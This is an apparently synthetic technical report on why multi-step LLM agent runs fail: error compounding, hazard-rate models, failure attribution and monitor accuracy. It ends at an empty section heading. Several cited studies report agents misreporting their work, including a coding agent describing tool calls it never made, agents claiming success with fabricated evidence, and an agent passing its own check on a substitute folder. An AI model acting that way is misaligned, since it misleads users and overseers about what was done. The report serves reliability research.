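# Debugging Multi-Step LLM Agent Workflows: Compounding Errors and Monitoring Agents

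## What an agent workflow is and why its faults are hard to trace

An agent is a large language model (LLM) that works in a loop. It chooses an action, such as running a command or searching a database, reads the result, and chooses again until the task seems done. An agent workflow is a task carried out by one or more agents. Companies use these workflows to write software, answer research questions and deal with customers, and a single task can take dozens or hundreds of steps. Debugging a workflow means finding out why a task came out wrong and changing something so that it comes out right. Faults are hard to trace because each step builds on the ones before it, so an early mistake can affect everything that follows while nothing looks wrong. The mistake also may not recur when the task is run again, since the agent may act differently. This report covers unintended mistakes and unreliable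 behaviour, not agents that try to evade oversight.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Ordinary software first assembles a prompt, which is the text the model receives. It contains instructions, a list of available tools, some facts about the machine, and the user's request. The model responds with either a message to the user, which ends the loop, or a request for a tool call, for example to list the files in a folder. If it requests a tool call, the software runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt, and queries the model again.

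The harness is the ordinary software around the model. It builds the model's input, runs the tools and controls when the run stops. It also has to keep the input within the context window, the limit on how much text the model can process at once. When a Codex conversation grows too long, for example, the harness replaces it with a shorter list of items that represents it. The harness and the model are hard to judge separately, and Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that evaluating an agent means evaluating both together.

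A step is one turn of the loop, made up of the model's reasoning, its action, and the result. A run is one attempt at a task from first step to last, and a trace is the stored record of a run. Many papers call the trace a trajectory or a transcript.

Some workflows use several agents. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a lead agent that plans an investigation and creates subagents, each of which searches the web in its own context window and reports its findings. The lead agent combines the findings and decides whether to search further. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, describes a newer arrangement in which the model writes a script that runs many subagents at once, on jobs such as changing 500 files. In these workflows, one agent's output becomes another's input, so a fault noticed in one agent's trace may have its cause in another's.

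A language model writes text in small units called tokens. For each position, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one token from that distribution and adds it to the text. Because of this random draw and other sources of variation, the same prompt can yield a correct command in one run and a wrong one in the next.

Each action the model takes becomes part of the input for later steps. Let h be the history of a run so far. The model samples an action a from a distribution p(a | h), the tools return a result o, and the next step starts from the longer history (h, a, o). In Codex, each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one. A wrong guess at step 2 is still in the model's input at step 20, along with everything the model has written based on it, unless the harness has shortened the conversation. Actions also change things outside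 the prompt, such as files, database entries, or a terminal's working directory. Later steps run with those changes in place, whether or not the prompt mentions them.

### Why an agent can go wrong without stopping

A conventional program often stops close to its fault. When a Java program attempts something it cannot do, it throws an exception, stops, and prints a stack trace, which lists the functions active at that moment, innermost first. *Do Stack Traces Help Developers Fix Bugs?* (Schröter, Bettenburg and Premraj, 2010) measured how close these lists come to the defect, using bug reports from Eclipse, a large programming environment. It examined 3,940 fixed bugs that had a stack trace in the report and could be matched to a code change. For 2,321 of them, almost 60%, the fix was in a function on the list. Of those fixes, 40% were in the top function and close to 90% were in the top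 ten.

The comparison makes conventional software look slightly easier to debug than it is. Fewer than one in ten Eclipse bug reports contained a stack trace, and a program that prints a wrong number without crashing produces none. But a stack trace, when there is one, gives the developer a short list of places to look.

*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) contrasts programs that throw an exception at the point of failure with agents that fail silently because of a bad decision many steps earlier. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) draws on bug reports from four open-source agent projects and identifies 255 bugs that appear only when the model gives a particular response and the harness handles it badly. In 108 of them, the agent seemed to run normally but produced a fluent, wrong result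 without warning the user. Another 71 were crashes, and the rest appeared as error messages, repeated retries or a frozen session. The mix varied widely by project. In LangChain, a framework for building agents, 37 of the 47 bugs were crashes, compared with 2 of the 82 in Codex. Because the sample includes only bugs that users noticed and reported, it probably understates how common silent failures are.

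Two of the Codex reports describe faults that produced no error message. In one, the agent reported that it had started a development server, opened the browser's developer tools and inspected a network request. The user had never given it access to those tools, and the harness had no record of the calls. In the other, the harness condensed a long conversation into a summary that left out the agent's own edits. The agent then wrote a new plan as though it had just begun, and waited for the user. To discover either fault, the user had to compare the agent's account with the tool log or the files.

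A conventional program that expects a number and receives an error page usually can't continue, but a language model can continue from any text. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) calls the kind of failure that can result "fail-plausible" and documents a case from a personal-assistant system that Wu operates. A logging bug stored a web server's error page in a file where a later job expected news. The model read the page and wrote an industry analysis about a crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The system sent this to the user as a routine digest, and every automated test passed. Wu studied a single system and collected only incidents that had gone unnoticed for a time, so the case is evidence that such failures happen, but not of how often.

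### One failed run, step by step

For *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) collected agent runs on Terminal-Bench. Agents carry out its tasks by typing commands, and its tests check only the final state of the machine. In one example, the model GPT-5, working in a harness called Terminus2, had to build a website inside a git repository (a folder whose history git records) and then commit the site (save it to that history).

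At step 2, the agent ran a command to find the repository and move into it. The command printed nothing and left the agent outside the repository. This looked like success because changing folders normally prints nothing when it works. With the command written this way, a search that finds no repository doesn't cause an error. The command-line tools convert the empty result into a dot, which stands for the current folder, so the agent stays where it is.

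At step 6 the agent ran git commands to set up a branch, a named line of work within the repository, and began to build the site in the folder /app. Git normally prints an error when these commands are run outside a repository, but the trace, as Zhao and colleagues reproduce it, shows no output here either. They mark this step as the lock-in, the point after which the run never recovered. The agent wrote every page of the site in /app from step 7 to step 22, and no error appeared. At step 23 it ran a git command to collect the finished files and got an error saying that the folder was not a repository. This was 17 steps after the lock-in and 21 steps after the command that went wrong.

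The run shows the difference between an error, a failure and a visible symptom. An error is a wrong step, or a wrong belief or file that a step leaves behind. The command at step 2 was an error, and so was the belief it left in the prompt that the agent was now inside the repository. A failure is a run that ends without doing the task correctly. A visible symptom is something in the trace that reveals a problem to a person or a program, such as git's message at step 23. Someone who started from that message would inspect the command at step 23, which was correct but was run in the wrong folder. They could make the message disappear by creating a new repository in /app, but the site would still be in the wrong folder.

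A run can succeed despite errors. Zhao and colleagues found that 71% of the successful runs in their collection had recovered from at least one. The first mistake in a run is therefore not always the decisive error. The first mistake is the earliest wrong step, whether or not the run later recovers. A decisive error is one whose correction would have turned a failed run into a success, and benchmarks take the earliest if there are several. For example, if an agent misreads a file at step 3, corrects itself at step 5, and makes an unrelated mistake at step 12 that makes the run fail, the first mistake is at step 3 and the decisive error is at step 12. In the git run, step 2 seems to be both.

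Identifying step 2 as the decisive error is tentative. A language model drafted the labels for each failed run, and two annotators then reviewed the run and settled the labels with hindsight. They did not rerun step 2 with the right folder to see whether the task then succeeded. The lock-in also describes only what happened in this run, since at step 23 the agent could in principle still have looked for the repository elsewhere and moved the site into it. The delay before the error became visible was extreme here, but a lag of about ten steps between the decisive error and a visible sign was typical of the failed runs in the study.

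A run can go wrong without any command failing. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a repository. The agent messaged the wrong person, assumed the message had reached Turner, and carried on without ever checking. Chat software wouldn't normally reject a valid message because it was sent to the wrong person.

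### The four jobs of debugging

Debugging starts with detecting that a run has failed. Terminal-Bench has tests for this, but most working deployments don't have a test for every task, and the agent's own closing message is a poor substitute. In an example from Anthropic's guide to evaluation, a flight-booking agent announces a booking, but the run has succeeded only if the reservation exists in the database. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about software builds, which can finish and still produce a program that does not work. Developers often use another program to detect failures. A monitor checks a run in progress and flags faults. A judge is a language model that assesses a run or a step, usually after the run is over.

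Next, someone has to identify the agent and the step responsible for the failed run, which researchers call failure attribution. Symptoms are a weak guide to the cause. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) reports that different faults can show similar symptoms, and recommends structured records of reasoning, tool calls and state changes. In the git run, the responsible step is step 2, so a search of only the last few steps would miss it.

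The third job is to confirm that the suspected step caused the failure. Engineers usually do this by replay, which means rerunning a recorded run from a chosen step with the earlier steps held fixed. In the git run, an engineer could keep step 1, put the agent in the correct folder at step 2 and let it continue. One successful rerun would be only weak evidence that the folder was the problem, because the model might have sampled a better command this time even without the correction.

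The remaining task is to repair either the current run or whatever made the mistake likely. People disagree about where a repair belongs. Chen and colleagues found that users often asked for safeguards in the harness, while developers blamed the model. *Building an internal agent*, a practitioner's account of introducing agents at work, adds the prompt as a third possibility, since the "bugs" that colleagues report are often ambiguities in it. For the git run, one possible repair is to have the harness print the current folder after every command, which would have shown the model the missing fact at step 2.

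Wang and colleagues instead divide the work into monitoring, anomaly detection, root cause localization and resolution, while Huo and colleagues group the research into capturing traces, diagnosing failures and turning the diagnosis into a fix. Neither scheme has a separate stage for confirmation, but each should, because a fix for the wrong step can appear to work as long as random variation between runs produces good results.

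### Precision, recall and false alarm rate

Monitors and judges sometimes miss real faults and sometimes flag sound work. In a made-up example, a monitor checks 1,000 runs, 100 of which are faulty.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Faulty runs | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Sound runs | 27 | 873 | 900 |
| Total | 57 | 943 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of real faults that the monitor flags (30 of 100, or 30%). The false alarm rate is the share of fault-free cases that it flags (27 of 900, or 3%). Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real faults (30 of 57, or about 53%). The same arithmetic works if the cases are single steps instead of whole runs, but a figure for one is weak evidence about the other.

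Nearly half of this monitor's alarms are false, even with a false alarm rate of only 3%, because sound runs outnumber faulty ones nine to one. Zhao and colleagues tested a real monitor with similar rates. It read the opening part of a run and judged whether the run was already past its lock-in. Its recall was 28.8% at best, and it flagged 2–3% of the early portions of successful runs, but its precision was 82%. One reason for the higher precision is that half of the 600 runs in the test had failed, five times the share in the table. On a workflow that rarely fails, the same monitor would have lower precision even if its recall and false alarm rate stayed the same.

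## How the chance of failure grows with the number of steps

The simplest model of a long run assumes that an agent gets each step wrong independently with probability e, and that a single wrong step ruins the run. The chances of getting each step right multiply, so the agent completes all T steps with probability (1 − e)^T. With e = 1%, it completes 90% of 10-step tasks, 37% of 100-step tasks, and 13% of 200-step tasks. Its chance of success falls below one half at 69 steps.

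The formula also gives the accuracy that a long task requires. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) calculate that the success rate falls to a chosen level s after about ln(s)/ln(1 − e) steps. When the error rate e is small and s is one half, this is roughly 0.69/e, so halving the error rate doubles the length of task that an agent can finish half the time. For example, raising accuracy from 99% to 99.5% moves the halfway point from step 69 to step 139. They find this encouraging because a gain that looks trivial on a single-step test can make much longer tasks possible. But high reliability still requires a very low error rate. To finish 200 steps nine times out of ten, an agent can make a mistake on only about one step in 1,900, which is why some developers sample each step several times and take a vote.

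The formula assumes that every step has the same error rate, that a mistake at one step doesn't make a mistake at the next more likely, and that the agent never recovers. Sinha and colleagues adopt these assumptions only for illustration and note that real models depart from them. No equally simple formula has replaced this one, though. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, still lists as an open question whether any general theory can predict reliability on long tasks.

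### Half-lives and falling hazard rates

The hazard rate is the chance of failing at the next step, given no failure so far. In the formula it is a constant, e. Most of the debate about whether it is constant in practice uses data from METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. METR measures a task's length by how long a human takes to do it, not by the number of steps the agent takes, so the hazard rate in this debate is the chance of failure per minute of human work.

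Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents fail at a constant rate over the course of a task. The chance of success then falls exponentially with task length, and each agent has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task. Ord's explanation was that a long task is a chain of subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

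If the hazard rate is constant, an agent's 80% horizon (the length of task it completes 80% of the time) should be 0.32 times its half-life, or 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data at the time, METR estimated an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough to 0.32 given the noise. The constant-rate curve also seemed to fit the data about as well as METR's own, with one adjustable parameter instead of two. But Ord compared the curves only by eye, and called for a formal test.

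Hamilton (2026) used the Weibull distribution, from survival analysis, to model the chance of success on a task of length t as exp(−(t/s)^κ), where s sets the time scale and κ sets the shape. The hazard rate is constant if κ is 1, falls as t grows if κ is below 1, and rises if κ is above 1. Hamilton's estimates of κ were below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for humans. These estimates suggest that an agent that has survived the early part of a task becomes less likely to fail in each further minute.

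This led Ord to concede, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), that the hazard rate probably isn't constant. Ord was convinced because κ came out below 1 for every model. The better fit alone would not have settled the question, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. Newer models had lower hazard rates at all lengths, but their κ had barely changed.

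The choice of curve makes little difference near a 50% success rate and a very large difference near 99%. METR uses a log-logistic curve, 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), where h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the horizon for any success rate p as h(1/p − 1)^(1/β). The table applies the three curves to an imaginary agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours.

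| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---:|---:|
| Constant hazard rate | 3.2 hours | 9 minutes |
| Log-logistic, β = 1 | 2.5 hours | 6 minutes |
| Weibull, κ = 0.6 | 1.5 hours | 31 seconds |

We can't tell from existing data which of these is right. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted better for seven models and the log-logistic for another seven, and estimated that telling the curves apart at very high success rates would take more than 10,000 tasks. A company that wants an agent to succeed 99 times out of 100 therefore can't work out the safe task length from a published 50% horizon.

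### Easy and hard tasks in the same curve

The hazard rate in these curves can fall even if no run becomes safer as it goes on. Suppose a benchmark contains equal numbers of easy and hard tasks at every length, and the agent has a constant 1% chance of failing at each step on easy tasks and a constant 10% chance on hard ones.

| Length in steps | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Average success | Apparent hazard rate at the next step |
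|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 5.5% |
| 10 | 90% | 35% | 63% | 3.5% |
| 20 | 82% | 12% | 47% | 2.2% |
| 50 | 61% | 0.5% | 31% | 1.1% |

The apparent hazard rate drops to a fifth of its starting value, although it hasn't fallen for any individual task. By 50 steps the agent fails nearly all the hard tasks, so almost all the remaining successes are on easy tasks, and the average hazard rate approaches the rate for easy ones.

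Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (November 2026), Ruiqi Zhao showed that any Weibull curve with κ of 1 or less, and any log-logistic curve with β of 1 or less, could come from tasks that each have a constant hazard rate, or even from tasks on which the hazard rate rises. Hamilton's estimates are therefore compatible with a hazard rate that falls, rises or stays constant during a task.

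Running the same task more than once can separate these cases. In the example, the agent completes 47% of the 20-step tasks. If the tasks were all equally hard, it would complete a given task twice in a row 22% of the time. With the mixture, it does so 34% of the time, because an easy task that goes well once will probably go well again. The agent's average success rate on 40-step tasks is also 34%, since at a constant hazard rate completing 20 steps twice is as likely as completing 40 steps once. Two successes at 20 steps would be more likely than one at 40 if the hazard rate rose within each task, and less likely if it fell.

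When real agents repeat a task, their results do agree strongly from run to run. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites results from τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. The older model GPT-4o succeeded in 61% of single attempts at the retail tasks. It passed all of eight attempts 25% of the time, compared with the roughly 2% expected if the tasks had been equally hard.

When Zhao applied the repeated-run test to METR's data, none of the main analyses showed a falling hazard rate. For the five leading models in METR's earlier release, the estimates pointed to a rising rate. The evidence was weaker in the newer release, where a stricter comparison using only runs made at different times pointed to a rising rate for three of the five leading models that allowed it. When Zhao kept only the tasks that METR had timed with real people, the evidence for a rising rate in the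 newer release disappeared.

Even this test assumes that the first part of a long task is as hard as a short task of the same length. Zhao checked this assumption on chains of small calculations in which each result feeds into the next. One version of each problem stopped after 24 calculations, and the other continued to 48 with the first 24 unchanged. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got the first 24 right in 697 of 800 runs of the shorter version but only 573 of 800 runs of the longer one. The gap appeared in all four of Zhao's experiments. In the one with a different model, gpt-oss-20b, accuracy on the shared part fell by 31.5 percentage points when the task grew from 48 to 96 calculations.

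Much of the drop came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, even though they added only 144 tokens for Qwen3-8B. These were single prompts without tools, so the effect may differ in size for agents. But it undermines the common shortcut of measuring an error rate e on short tasks and raising (1 − e) to a higher power to estimate success on longer ones. The same steps can have a higher error rate when they are part of a longer task.

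### Errors that make further errors likely

Sinha and colleagues tested whether errors are independent, using a task that requires no planning. They gave the model a dictionary in which each five-letter word stands for a number between −99 and 99. At each turn they named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total without writing out any reasoning. All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. But by turn 15, even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

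A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number, even when it started from a wrong total, so an old mistake didn't automatically count against later turns. Accuracy per turn still fell as the run went on, whereas a constant, independent error rate would have kept it level. Two possible reasons are that the input had become longer and that it now contained the model's own mistakes.

To separate the effect of length from the effect of earlier mistakes, Sinha and colleagues wrote the history themselves. They filled it with answers in the model's own format, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower than at the start, which shows an effect of length. Accuracy fell further as they raised the share of wrong answers, an effect they call self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were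 almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was error-free, but they too got worse when it contained mistakes. A plausible cause is that models are trained to produce likely continuations of text, and another wrong answer is a likely continuation of a series of wrong answers.

Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, behaved differently. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models were equally accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all right. Sinha and colleagues suggest this is because reinforcement learning rewards these models for correct answers instead of likely continuations, and because their earlier reasoning is no longer in the input, so they work out each turn afresh. Deleting old turns from the input also helped models that didn't reason, but telling them to check their answers only partly solved the problem.

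Self-conditioning in this narrow sense may therefore be a minor problem for agents built on reasoning models. But the scoring in this experiment deliberately excluded the effect of starting from a wrong total. In agent work, where later steps build on earlier ones, that effect is often the main way one error leads to another.

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from complete agent runs in which every step is labeled correct or incorrect. A step is incorrect if the agent commits to something that is wrong given the evidence it has at the time and that leads away from any path to a solution. The paper compares steps that follow a correct step with steps that follow an incorrect one. The last two columns below follow from the paper's figures if each step's label depends only on the label of the step before.

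| Type of task | Wrong after a correct step | Wrong after a wrong step | Implied share of wrong steps | Implied mean length of a streak |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Software engineering | 3.0% | 40.4% | 4.8% | 1.7 steps |
| Computer use | 5.3% | 58.1% | 11.2% | 2.4 steps |

Let a be the chance of a wrong step after a correct one, c the chance of a wrong step after a wrong one, and w the long-run share of wrong steps. In the long run, streaks of wrong steps must begin as often as they end, so (1 − w)a = w(1 − c), which gives w = a/(a + 1 − c). For software engineering, this is 0.03/(0.03 + 0.596), or 4.8%. A streak ends at each step with probability 1 − c, so its mean length is 1/(1 − c). If errors were independent at the same overall rate, the mean streak in software engineering would be 1.05 steps.

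When errors cluster, more runs contain no mistakes than if the same number of errors occurred independently. The software engineering runs averaged 28 steps. If 4.8% of steps were wrong independently of one another, about 25% of 28-step runs would contain no mistakes. With a 3% chance of a mistake after each correct step, 43% would contain none. A developer who puts the overall share of wrong steps into the simple formula will therefore overestimate how many runs contain mistakes and underestimate how many mistakes those runs contain.

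Some of the jump from 3% to 40% probably reflects runs that were difficult throughout, so its size doesn't measure how strongly one mistake causes the next. The figures pool many runs, and differences in task difficulty affect them as they did the hazard rate. Suppose 12% of the software runs had a 40% error rate at every step and the rest had no errors. Even if the errors within each run were independent, the pooled figures would still be 3% and 40%. A real split is unlikely to be so extreme, and the language models that Rahman and colleagues used as judges did trace many mistakes to earlier ones.

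### What recovery is worth

The remaining assumption is that an agent never recovers from a mistake. A three-state model shows how much this assumption matters. A run is either sound, contaminated (the agent has left behind a wrong belief or file) or failed. At each step, a sound run becomes contaminated with probability q, while a contaminated run becomes sound again with probability r, fails for good with probability b, and otherwise stays contaminated.

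At each step, a contaminated run fails with probability b or recovers with probability r, so the chance that it fails before it recovers is b/(b + r). If q is small, the run is sound nearly all the time, so new contamination begins at a rate of about q per step. The hazard rate is therefore about q·b/(b + r), and the half-life is about 0.69 divided by the hazard rate. Without recovery, r is zero and the hazard rate is q, as in the original formula.

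The table uses invented values, q = 0.03 and b = 0.05, and varies the chance of recovery. The last column gives the model's exact solution for a run that starts out sound.

| Recovery rate r | Approximate hazard rate | Approximate half-life | Exact half-life |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 3.0% | 23 steps | 44 steps |
| 0.05 | 1.5% | 46 steps | 63 steps |
| 0.2 | 0.6% | 116 steps | 130 steps |
| 0.5 | 0.27% | 254 steps | 268 steps |

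Raising r from 0.05 to 0.5 lengthens the half-life from about 46 to about 254 steps by the approximation, and from 63 to 268 by exact calculation, even though the agent makes new mistakes at the same rate. Halving q instead would only about double the half-life. The approximation underestimates the half-life because it ignores the time a run spends contaminated before it fails.

The step-to-step rates don't give a value for r, because a contaminated run may contain many steps that are correct in themselves. In the git example, the agent spent 16 steps building a website in the wrong folder. The share of runs that succeed despite a first mistake is a better guide. Rahman and colleagues put it at 30.5%, which suggests that r is less than half of b and that recovery removes only about a third of the hazard. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that no response in 95 failed runs fully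 removed the wrong state, but a sample of failed runs excludes the recoveries that worked.

In this model the hazard rate rises during a run, because a sound run has to become contaminated before it can fail. With r = 0.05, the hazard rate is zero at step 1, 0.15% at step 2 and 0.9% at step 11, and it levels off near 1.3%. Extrapolating from short tasks with the simple formula therefore overestimates success on longer ones. The model predicts 95% success on ten-step tasks. Applying the simple formula to that figure gives 82% success on forty-step tasks, but the model predicts 67%.

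### Measured decay

Khanal and colleagues looked for this kind of shortfall in real runs. They built 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, and grouped them by the time a human would need: up to 5 minutes (short), 5 to 30 minutes (medium), 30 minutes to 2 hours (long), and more than 2 hours. Ten open-weight models attempted each task three times. The comparison with the formula assumes that medium tasks take about twice as many steps as short ones, and long tasks about four times as many. A model's success rate on medium tasks should then be the square of its rate on short tasks, and its rate on long tasks should be the fourth power. The table shows four of the models, with the formula's prediction in brackets.

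| Model | Short | Medium | Long | Very long |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek V3 | 93% | 93% (86%) | 85% (74%) | 80% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 74% | 53% (54%) | 63% (30%) | 56% |
| Qwen3 30B | 76% | 48% (57%) | 22% (33%) | 34% |
| Mistral Nemo | 54% | 12% (29%) | 12% (8%) | 8% |
| Mean of all ten | 76% | 60% | 51% | 52% |

Khanal and colleagues report mixed results, though they conclude that reliability decays faster than the formula predicts, citing Qwen3 30B on long tasks and Mistral Nemo on medium ones. Five of the ten models fell short of the formula's prediction by more than a percentage point on medium tasks, but eight did better than predicted on long tasks. The three strongest models, DeepSeek V3, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5, did better than predicted at both lengths, though Kimi K2.5 did so by only about one point on long tasks.

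Where success did fall faster, Khanal and colleagues attribute it to agents that persist in a mistake once they have made it. Persistence alone can't produce this result under the simple formula, where the first mistake already ruins the run, but it can if mistakes take time to become fatal, as in the three-state model. The steps of longer tasks may also be harder from the start, as in Zhao's calculations. Consistent with this, Khanal and colleagues found that GLM-4.5 Air stopped before completing the first subtask in 1% of its runs on short tasks and 25% of its runs on very long ones, although the first subtask of a longer task may also be bigger.

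Average success levels off for the longest tasks, at 50.5% on long tasks and 52.1% on very long ones. The mixture of domains probably explains much of this. On a score that gives credit for partly finished work, software engineering fell from 0.90 on short tasks to 0.44 on very long ones, while document processing fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. Human time is also a poor guide to the number of steps. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, compared with 15 to 25 for a software task of the same length. The assumed doubling of steps can't hold equally in both domains, so a fair test of the formula would have to group tasks by the number of steps a correct solution needs.

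## How one wrong step spreads through a run

In the three-state model, a contaminated run carries a wrong belief or file until it recovers or fails. Three studies from the second half of 2026 follow errors through that period in real traces. Zhao and colleagues (July) covered terminal tasks, Rahman and colleagues (September) covered terminal, software and science tasks, and *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (November) covered agent teams.

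The July and September studies share data. About 71% of the runs in the July study come from the public collection behind *CodeTracer* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026), which Rahman and colleagues also used. Agreement between the two studies is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between separate samples would be.

### From the decisive error to the first visible sign

Zhao and colleagues collected Terminal-Bench runs from seven 2025 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, in three harnesses. They kept the 89 tasks that every combination of model and harness had attempted, which left 1,184 failed runs and 610 successful ones. The study leaves out runs that timed out, so it probably misses some of the runs in which agents struggled longest. Annotators marked three points in each failed run.

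| Time point | Meaning | Median step |
|---|---|---:|
| Decisive error | The error that determined the failure, judged with hindsight | 7 |
| Lock-in | The point after which the run never got back on course | about 12 |
| First visible sign | The first output that reveals the problem | about 16 |

The median failed run lasted 27 steps, so agents typically made the decisive error about a quarter of the way through. The two annotators of each run agreed closely on all three points, but both had seen the same draft from a language model, which may have made their answers more similar.

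The median gap between a run's decisive error and its lock-in, the time an agent had to correct itself, was only one step, even though the median error and median lock-in were about five steps apart. For example, suppose three runs have decisive errors at steps 2, 7 and 20 and lock in at steps 12, 8 and 20. The median error is at step 7 and the median lock-in at step 12, but the gaps are 10, 1 and 0 steps, with a median of 1. In the actual runs, 39% locked in at the same step as the error, while 20% stayed recoverable for more than ten steps. The delay of about ten steps before a visible sign also comes from comparing separate medians, so the typical delay within a run may be different.

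A mechanical check on another benchmark also found the first error well before the end. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentTether*, used τ-bench's lists of required actions to examine 83 banking tasks that a newer model, Qwen3.7-max, had failed. In 78 of them, the agent had omitted a required action or got one wrong. The first such error came a median of four required actions before the failure, and an average of 3.2 more checks failed after it. This doesn't prove that the first error caused the others, since an agent that gives up early, for example, misses every remaining action for the same reason.

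### What the decisive error usually is

Zhao and colleagues assigned one cause to each decisive error.

| Cause | Share of failed runs |
|---|---:|
| Acted on an unchecked assumption | 30.7% |
| Ignored or forgot a stated requirement | 14.9% |
| Misread a command's output | 4.4% |
| Continued despite contrary evidence | 4.1% |
| Acted before making basic checks | 3.7% |
| Lacked the necessary knowledge | 24.0% |
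| Chose a reasonable approach but carried it out wrongly | 8.8% |
| Met an obstacle outside its control | 8.8% |
| Other | 0.6% |

The first five rows cover failures in which the agent had the information it needed but misused it. They make up 57.9% of the failures, with a range of 44% to 80% across the 21 combinations of model and harness. Missing knowledge or skill accounts for another 32.8%.

One agent had to create a shared folder at /srv/shared. It ran the command with sudo, a program that runs other commands with administrator rights, and got the message "sudo: not found". This meant only that sudo was not installed, but the agent concluded that it lacked permission. Its next command created the folder without sudo and then, only if that worked, called sudo to add a group of users. The agent got the same message, which was evidence that it did have permission, because the shell would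 call sudo only after creating the folder. The agent nevertheless built a substitute folder in its home directory and set the access rules there. It then checked the rules on the substitute folder, so the check passed.

Annotators have to judge whether an agent misused information or lacked knowledge. They could reasonably have attributed the sudo case to the agent not knowing what the message meant. So the table is stronger evidence that agents often act on beliefs they could have checked than that a more knowledgeable model would make the same mistakes.

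The mistakes that are easiest to see in a trace are often consequences of earlier ones. Rahman and colleagues used language models to classify 6,967 mistakes. Faulty actions, such as invalid commands and pointless repetitions, made up 45% of all mistakes but only 24% of first mistakes. Reasoning and planning errors made up 35% of all mistakes and 46% of first mistakes. The judge model labeled 58% of mistakes in the first third of a run as new rather than consequences of earlier ones, compared with 39% in the last third. A second judge model agreed only moderately about which mistakes were new, so the direction of the decline is more reliable than its size.

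### What agents do after a mistake

Most agents in the July study kept working after lock-in. Zhao and colleagues count every step after that point as wasted. They sorted the failed runs by what the agent mainly did after lock-in and calculated each behaviour's share of the wasted steps.

| Main behaviour after lock-in | Share of failed runs | Share of wasted steps | Median steps |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
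| Stopped quickly | 18% | 4% | 2 |
| Tried to repair the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Repeated the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Ran checks that could not change the result | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Claimed success with fabricated evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |

Repairing the wrong problem used the most resources. These agents had detected a problem but misjudged its cause, and they based each new repair on the same misjudgement. Fabrication occurred in 26% of failed runs, more often than the table suggests, because the table counts only the main behaviour in each run. In 84% of cases it began at or after lock-in, so it was usually a response to earlier problems, not the original fault.

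Of the successful runs, 71% contained an error. These runs took a median of five steps to recover, while recovery attempts that failed lasted a median of twelve. Failed runs can also contain successful recoveries. *AgentRx* (2026) describes a web-browsing agent that could not open the documents it needed at step 3, got past that problem, and failed later for another reason.

Visible error signals were about equally common in successful runs (74%) and failed ones (72%). But the agent responded to at least one signal in 92% of successful runs, and did so before lock-in in only 37% of failed ones. Zhao and colleagues conclude that recovery depends on whether the agent acts on the signal. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because a successful run has no lock-in, so a response at any time counts. In a failed run, the first visible signal often comes after lock-in, when a response is not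 counted.

Rahman and colleagues judged recovery by whether a run eventually solved its task. Human annotators reviewed 2,518 runs and marked the first mistake in each run that contained one. Among the runs with a mistake, the agent never solved the task in 69.5%, never acknowledged the mistake in its written reasoning in 38.5%, and carried on without correcting it in 72.6%. All three happened together in only 13.7%. Most agents noticed their mistake, usually after an error message, but most runs still failed. Agents noticed a mistake without such a message in only about one run in seven.

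In their September study, Rahman and colleagues marked a mistake in only 23% of solved runs on Terminal-Bench, compared with 71% in the July study. Their stricter definition of a mistake probably explains much of the gap, because it excludes many slips that an agent corrects at once.

### Why software agents recover more often

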